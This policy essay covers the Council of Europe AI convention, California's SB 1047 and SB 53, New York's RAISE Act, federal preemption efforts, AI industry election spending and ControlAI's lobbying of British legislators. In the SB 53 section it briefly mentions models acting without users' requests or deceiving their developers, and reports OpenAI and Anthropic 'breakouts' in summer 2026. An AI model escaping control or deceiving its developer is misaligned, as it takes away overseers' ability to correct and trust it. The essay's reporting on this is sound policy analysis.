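Governments still disagreed about basic wording in December 2023. A draft from that month, in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, has three rival versions of one sentence in the preamble. One would have committed states to fostering "lawful, ethical, non-discriminatory, accountable, safe and transparent" AI. The final version mentions only "trustworthiness". A preamble imposes no duties, but negotiators also settled several disputes in the main text by choosing broader words.

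### The duties

The treaty covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from their design to their retirement (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Subject | What a state must do |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Keep the development and use of AI consistent with the human rights law that already binds the state |
| Democracy and the rule of law | Try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, independent courts or access to justice; try to protect people's ability to form opinions freely |
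| General principles | Have measures on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability |
| Risk assessment | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life; consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium |
| Remedies | Have measures that give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain to an authority |
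| Oversight | Have an independent body check compliance; report to the other states within two years of joining, and regularly after that |

The explanatory report describes the treaty's aim as applying existing obligations to a new technology, and the treaty creates no new human rights. For most duties, a state must "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law can be enough if it already fulfils the duty. Guidance to officials, court rulings and agreements with industry can also count as measures.

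### Companies, national security and defence

The main dispute in the talks was whether the treaty should cover companies, which build most AI systems. According to press reports at the time, the United States wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and let each state decide whether to cover companies, while the EU wanted it to cover both.

Under the compromise, in Article 3, every state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's coverage of public bodies and companies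 to the setting in which states negotiated it.

The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists only three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to companies, and so will the EU, through the AI Act. Ukraine will take other measures, which its declaration does not describe.

The other compromise is that a state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not define national security or appoint anyone to check a government's claim that an activity protects it. So the treaty covers police who use face recognition to find a thief, but if an intelligence service used the same software on protesters, its government could argue that the treaty did not apply.

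The treaty does not cover national defence, so it does nothing about autonomous weapons. The Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes defence from its work, so this was less of a concession than it seems. The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights.

The treaty allows only one formal reservation. A federal country can limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its regions. Where the regions are in charge, the central government only has to encourage them to act. This could matter in the United States, where individual states have written many of the laws on AI.

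### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to rank job applicants, and the program marks down people with career gaps, many of them women who took time off to raise children. The treaty's explanatory report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations, so the treaty covers this kind of program. But the chain is a private company hiring for itself, so the government's duties depend on which option the government chose for private companies.

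If it chose the same option as Norway, it would have to:

- make sure that its ban on sex discrimination works when a program does the ranking;
- have rules for finding and reducing the program's risks, keeping records of them and, where appropriate, testing the program before its first use;
- see that a rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and can complain to an authority;
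- give an independent body the powers, expertise and resources to check compliance.

The rules on information also cover decisions "substantially informed" by AI, so the chain could not avoid them by having a recruiter approve the program's list. If a chatbot conducted the interviews, the government would also have to try to ensure that applicants knew they were talking to a machine.

A government that chose Ukraine's option could do less, such as publishing guidance or asking retailers to sign a code of conduct, as long as this addressed the risk. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), officials and advisers discussed voluntary industry pledges and codes of ethics as ways to implement the treaty, though Switzerland is also preparing legislation. A government could not choose this option if the program ranked applicants for a ministry.

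Under either option, the treaty alone would probably not let the applicant sue the chain. For example, it would not bind companies directly or give individuals legal claims in Switzerland, according to Bär & Karrer's *No Swiss AI Act*. She would have to rely on national law. The treaty provides no court to hear her case if that law is too weak, although she might have a separate claim under the European Convention on Human Rights. Other states could raise the problem when the treaty's members meet at the Conference of the Parties, but the Conference can only make recommendations.

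### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

The treaty enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania became the 21st signatory in June.

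In late October, Overheid.nl still listed only the EU's ratification. Because of the waiting period, the treaty cannot enter into force before February 2027, even if four more signatories ratified right after that.

| Group | Signed | Not signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, on behalf of its 27 members | Yes | – | Yes |
| The other 19 members of the Council of Europe | 15, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Turkey | None |
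| The 11 other states that negotiated | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru | None |

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from Council members. EU countries have not signed separately, so in practice those three will have to come from the Council's 19 members outside the EU.

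The treaty's signatures cover 47 countries, counting all 27 EU members, though an encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, says more than 50 have endorsed it. Signing is a weak commitment. A state that has signed should not act against the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's duties until it has ratified and the treaty is in force.

Few signatories seem to be in a hurry. Switzerland will not consult the public on its implementing law until spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial intelligence*. In June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when Britain would ratify the convention. The minister gave no date and replied that it "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

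The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, and Canada and Japan signed it during the Paris summit. President Trump's administration seems unlikely to ratify it, since it would not sign even the non-binding Paris statement.

### Strength against membership

Critics think the treaty requires too little. A commentator quoted in Finextra's *Governments sign up to Council of Europe AI framework convention* found it "so general and unspecific" that nobody could tell whether or how anyone would enforce it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, Doughty Street Chambers, a group of London barristers, complains that the language is largely "encouragement and promotion rather than precisely drawn legal rights". That criticism fits the article on digital skills, which requires states to "encourage and promote" them, but it fits the articles on remedies and oversight less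 well. A government with no independent body to check compliance would plainly be in breach, though it would be much harder to fault a government whose body had only weak rules to apply.

The explanatory report justifies the flexibility by citing the variety of legal systems among the negotiating states and the wide range of uses for AI. Supporters can also argue that a stricter treaty might have attracted few countries outside the EU, which already had stricter rules. The treaty's value would then be in committing countries without such rules, especially the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

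So far the results only partly support this argument. Five of the eleven outside states signed, and some of them might have refused a text that imposed the same duties on companies everywhere. But none of the five has ratified the treaty. The only signatory to ratify is the EU, where it changes least because the EU will implement it mainly through the AI Act. The treaty does not yet bind any country that lacked comparable rules.

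Switzerland is the supporters' best evidence. Its government decided against a Swiss version of the AI Act, but in February 2025 it committed to ratifying the treaty and changing Swiss law where necessary. Officials are now drafting rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The treaty was mild enough for the government to accept, yet it still required new law. A critic could reply that it also gave the government a respectable alternative to stricter rules.

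Supporters also expect the treaty to grow. It is a framework convention, and its preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. The UN climate convention of 1992 began similarly, without binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added limits for rich countries five years later, but the United States never ratified it. Strengthening the AI treaty could be even harder, because amendments take effect only after every party accepts them. Any reluctant state that joins can therefore block stricter amendments, although willing states could still write a separate protocol.

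Any existing party can also block some states from joining. Once the treaty is in force, a state that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only if every party agrees to invite it.

On the five-step scale, the treaty is still a public promise, and it will become a binding rule if four more signatories ratify it. It is hard to tell how much campaigners contributed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, urged negotiators to cover the private sector in full, but the EU also wanted companies covered and had far more power to insist on it.

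## State laws on frontier AI in the US, and the election spending that followed

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so some states have written their own. California's legislature passed a demanding bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which he signed. New York enacted its own law that December. Part of the AI industry wanted Congress to override such laws, and from August 2025 its investors and executives spent large sums on elections. Anthropic and other supporters of regulation then funded a rival campaign.

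### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The version the California Legislature passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The operations threshold was ten times the one for the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act.

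Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol. Before using or releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. Sixteen companies had promised much the same in Seoul that May, but under SB 1047 the state's Attorney General could have sued them.

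If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

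Wiener had already softened the bill by then. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier version, describes a new Frontier Model Division that could change which models the law covered. Anthropic had asked legislators in writing to drop this division and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. The final text has no such division, and its largest fines require actual harm or an imminent threat. Because legislators carried out several of Anthropic's written requests, this is one of the clearer cases of an AI company influencing a bill.

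### Who wanted the bill, and who didn't

The changes narrowly persuaded Anthropic, which wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also gave cautious support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it, including some whose employers were lobbying against it.

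Researchers were also divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supporting the bill and Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposing it. Li and others argued that nobody would dare to release an open model, which anyone can download and change, if developers had to be able to shut down every copy. The final text answered that objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But it still required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe, and a company can't do much about how others modify a model once it has released it openly.

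OpenAI argued that risks to national security were a matter for Congress. Wiener's supporters thought this meant having no rules, because Congress was not close to passing any.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored how people used a model, and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

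Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and gave this as a reason to take care with regulation. The advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that his veto was a setback for the whole world. Wiener replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", according to his office.

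Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that a bill covering small models as well would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He suspected that Newsom was worried about harm to the industry, had given in to lobbyists, or was thinking of a presidential campaign. The law that Newsom signed a year later supports the argument about small models, since it also applies only to the largest models and adds an exemption for companies with lower revenue. It doesn't show which of the suspected motives Newsom had, and he may have been sincere when he also asked for rules based on evidence.

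### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help him find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court. Li had opposed SB 1047 and recently founded an AI company, so Mowshowitz expected the group to recommend regulating particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

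The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended instead that developers publish more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, that outsiders be able to check their claims, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener had introduced a small bill, SB 53, earlier that year, and in July he expanded it along these lines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

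| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it, publish an edited copy | Write, follow and publish it; explain any important change within 30 days |
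| Dangerous models | No use or release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new model |
| Models used only inside the company | Same limits as for release | Confidential summary of risks to the state, normally every three months |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it quickly | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
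| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million |
| Public computing cluster for research | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 still requires companies to have a plan but drops most of the rules on what the plan must achieve. A company decides which risks are too high. It could later weaken its framework, much as Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, if it published the new version and its reasons. But it must follow the version in force and may not make misleading claims about it.

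Most of the cuts addressed complaints from industry. The committee's analysis lists a dozen changes during the summer of 2025 alone, including the removal of audits that would have started in 2030 and a tenfold reduction in the maximum fine. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, still opposed it. One change, however, broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths, in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final version.

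SB 53 also narrowed SB 1047's rules on reporting loss of control, a cut that looks more serious now than it did in 2025. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. There are no reports of injuries from the OpenAI and Anthropic breakouts of summer 2026, so California's law probably did not require either company to report them, although they are arguably the most worrying kind of accident so far.

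### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former software engineer, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with California's law.

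| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
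| Supervision | Attorney General and homeland security officials | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

The law takes effect in January 2027. It still goes further than California's on incidents and gives the work to a dedicated office. But both governors removed the power to stop a dangerous model, the part of the original bills that companies disliked most. So far no American state can keep a frontier model off the market because of the harm it might cause.

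### Attempts at preemption

Opponents of state laws first tried to preempt them through Congress. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal money for broadband, and then by cutting it to five years. The compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

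That vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. But many Republicans did oppose the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had written against it. Many of them were defending laws on child safety, deepfakes or consumer fraud rather than laws on frontier models.

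Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with the same goal. A president cannot cancel a state law, so he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and asked for a draft national law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

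Early in 2026 the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Fiefia kept criticising the industry's political spending and won his race for the state senate.

By early December 2026, Congress had still not overridden state AI laws. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, which had defended state laws, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft would override some state laws. Outside evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic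 said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. In November, Dario Amodei publicly outlined tougher federal rules.

When Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group in February, it said the group opposed efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. Anthropic had not exactly contradicted itself, because that statement left room for overriding state laws in return for a good federal law. But the draft suggested that Anthropic would accept less in return than many of its allies had assumed.

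### One national rule or fifty

The industry argues for preemption on the grounds that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China (The Next Web, 2026). A company that sells the same model everywhere can't easily build one version for Texas and another for New York, so it tends to follow the strictest state's rules. Californian legislators then set policy for people in other states who never voted for them. States also lack the federal government's intelligence about foreign attackers and its experts on nuclear and biological weapons.

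The states reply that Congress has had years to write a national rule, and that the 2025 moratorium would have cancelled their laws without replacing them with comparable duties. That second objection would not apply to a federal standard with real duties. California has prepared for such a standard on incident reporting, where SB 53 allows state officials to designate federal rules that companies can follow instead of the state's own.

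The complaint about conflicting laws is weak so far for frontier AI, because New York largely copied California and both laws spare small companies. A developer that already publishes a framework for the EU can reuse much of it. The complaint is stronger for AI in hiring, insurance or health care, where states have taken different approaches and small businesses also have to comply. California accepts the same argument within its own borders, since SB 53 stops its cities and counties from making their own rules on the same risks.

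### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation and a single set of national rules, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

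Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. It had over $50 million in April, and the only donation disclosed by then was Anthropic's $20 million. The network also has a super PAC for each party and a third that supports both. Amodei gave $1 million to the third, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

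*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its donation to Public First Action could not be spent on elections. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money paid for the non-profit's other work, more of what other donors gave was free for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats.

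The two networks agree on more than their advertisements suggest. Both say they want some safeguards, and both want to protect children online, according to a CNBC report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu. They disagree mainly about what to do about state laws. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, said Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for those laws. He thought none of this would necessarily have happened without that support.

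### The race in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first big target. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win. A single new member of Congress could not have done much for or against AI regulation. The technology writer Molly White told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the interest in him was a message to other candidates who might take a side on AI. If he lost, other legislators might hesitate to write similar laws.

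Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million for him, for the total of $27 million in Rogelberg's title. Sledge counts only the two main networks and puts the total at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of what those networks spent in primaries that year.

Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher was an unlikely candidate for an industry that wanted light rules, since he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

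Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. But $19 million of advertising in his favour may explain the rise at least as well. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He was the expected winner, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him.

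So Leading the Future saw the candidate it had spent against lose, but it did not gain a friendlier member of Congress, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of regulation. It is harder to know whether the attack frightened other legislators, because those who decide not to introduce a bill seldom announce it. Fiefia's win in Utah on the same day suggests that a candidate could take on the industry and still win, at least if the super PACs had not singled that candidate out.

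### The November results

Before New York, the results had been mixed. Public First's $1.6 million probably helped Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who led by just over 1,000 votes in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two weeks later, AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often" in Illinois, as Fortune (2026) put it.

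After June, the AI networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in that period, mostly on safe seats. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats.

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The table shows some of the closer races in which AI groups spent money. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan, and the others come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

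| Race | Spending by AI groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
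| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Public First called the night "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the Republicans it backed did not do well either. The simplest explanation for most of these results is that it was a bad year for Republicans.

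AI played some part in the midterms, mostly through data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That was far more than all the AI super PACs spent in total. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of rapid AI development, but it doesn't give the share among Republicans who kept their seats, so its figures don't show whether those records hurt the Republicans who lost.

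Electricity bills and water use worried voters more than the risks that SB 53 covers. Newsweek's scores for the two parties were close on safety and regulation and differed widely only on data centres. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. The election therefore gave the new Congress little guidance on frontier AI, although Republicans can no longer pass preemption without Democratic votes.

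### What a win rate hides

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 25 of 28 primaries, according to the CNBC report. Political groups often publish such win rates, but they measure a group's influence only if its money changed who won.

A group can announce a high win rate even if its advertisements don't change a single vote. If it backs 80 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and ten who each have an even chance, it can expect 76 wins from the favourites and five from the rest, or 81 out of 90, which is a win rate of 90%.

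Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, did something like this in 2026. A spokesman gave its success rate as roughly 92%. White (2026) sorted the races by how close they were in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting losing campaigns.

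Money can still make a difference in a district that one party always wins, because the primary decides who represents it and few people vote in primaries. Fox News reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in such districts, all of whom faced challengers from their own party. Sledge found that most of the networks' money in primaries went to races whose outcome was in doubt. A fair test of the money's effect would compare candidates with similar chances who did and did not get it, but no one seems to have done that for AI election spending.

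A donor may also back a candidate who is certain to win because a grateful member of Congress may return phone calls. White thinks that rewarding loyal allies is part of the purpose. If donors give for these reasons, any influence would appear in later votes and amendments, which a win rate doesn't measure.

### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake. According to Sledge, the strategy was to raise a very large fund, spend it on friendly candidates of both parties and punish a few critics. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had been hard on the cryptocurrency industry. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

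The following July, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The industry had long wanted such a law, and 18 Senate Democrats voted for it. This is the best evidence that the strategy works, but it isn't proof, because President Trump, whose family had gone into the cryptocurrency business, also wanted the law.

Brown then ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, but by November 2026 voters had turned against his party. Brown's results followed the national mood both times, which suggests that Fairshake had claimed too much credit in 2024. Legislators who believed the claim may still have voted differently because of it. The threat of such spending can influence legislators even if the spending has no effect on voters, until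 an election shows that it doesn't work.

AI companies were never well placed to use the cryptocurrency industry's election strategy. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency in 2024, and nobody with comparable money opposed the industry, so politicians could please it with little political risk. With AI, a rival network was ready to spend as much or more, and opponents could attack candidates for accepting the industry's help. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

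SB 53 has reached the "binding rule" step of the five-step scale, and the RAISE Act will reach it in January 2027. Campaigners can claim much of the credit in California, where Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the committee's analysis traces SB 53 to the veto of SB 1047. The companies that opposed SB 1047 can claim as much credit for what SB 53 leaves out. There is little evidence yet that SB 53 has changed companies' conduct, since most of those it covers had published safety frameworks before they had to. Federal preemption of state AI laws has stayed on the official agenda since 2025 but has not become law. The election spending drew a lot of attention to AI regulation, but no one has traced a vote in Congress to it.

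## Briefing British legislators one by one

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, concentrates on sitting legislators. In September 2024, its staff began asking British parliamentarians for individual meetings, warning them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and inviting them to sign a public statement. By May 2026, 125 had signed. Some later proposed emergency powers over AI and a ban on superintelligence, but the government rejected both.

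### From a cold email to an amendment

In the four-sentence statement, the signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as many did in the one-sentence statement of 2023. They welcome specialised AI but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise, made in Labour's 2024 election manifesto, of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they do not ask for a ban.

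Most of the figures on the campaign come from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Both writers disclosed these ties and asked for criticism.

| Step | What happens | Known number by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold outreach | Staff write to legislators they have never met | Unknown |
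| Briefing | Staff explain the risk, in person or online | More than 160 meetings |
| Signature | The legislator signs the statement | 125: 93 in the Commons and Lords, 32 in the devolved legislatures |
| Public statement | The legislator speaks or writes about superintelligence | Unknown |
| Parliamentary action | Supporters use debates, amendments and bills | Two Lords debates and one amendment; a bill followed in September |

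The number of signatures is the easiest figure to check because the signatures are public. ControlAI is the only source for the number of meetings and the success rate. It gives the starting date as November 2024 on its website, but lgonza gives December.

### What a signature cost

ControlAI reports that 48.5% of its briefings with legislators who did not yet support the campaign led to a signature. The figure excludes legislators who signed by email or before the meeting began.

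That rate can't account for all 125 supporters. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted legislators, a 48.5% success rate would have produced only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters, more than a third, probably signed without being persuaded by a briefing. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures.

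About three people worked on the British briefings for 16 months, a total of 48 months of work. That is about eight working days for each of the 125 supporters, or about 13 for each of the 78 signatures that came from briefings. At an assumed £100,000 a year per adviser, including office and travel, the four staff-years would cost £400,000, which is £3,200 per supporter or about £5,100 per signature from a briefing. These estimates leave out ControlAI's other staff, who brought the total to between 9 and 15 and worked partly on media and on other countries.

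### Comparison with older campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any of them. The table takes three of the eight. Its last two columns are calculated from the assessment's figures.

| Campaign | Legislators | Months | Staff working on parliament | Legislators per month | Staff-months per legislator |
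|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | About 3 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 0.4–0.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 1.0–2.0 |

ControlAI recruited supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour but used about as much staff time per supporter. All 87 supporters of the People's Pledge were MPs, while ControlAI had recruited only about 47 MPs after 16 months. The Big Ask recruited even faster, but it had a far larger staff and asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion.

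In ControlAI's favour, it started with no contacts and a subject few legislators had thought about, while the People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The eight campaigns were also well known and fairly successful, so matching them is an achievement.

But these numbers only measure recruitment. Eighteen months after the Big Ask began, the government announced a climate bill, which became law two years later. ControlAI had achieved nothing comparable in a similar time. The assessment says nobody yet knows whether ControlAI's support in parliament will change policy, but it still recommends more funding, which it considers one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

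### What the signatures are worth

lgonza rates the statement as a demanding thing to sign. It was probably an easy one for many Labour members, who were asking a Labour government to keep its own promise. Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI. ControlAI's bill would do nothing about that.

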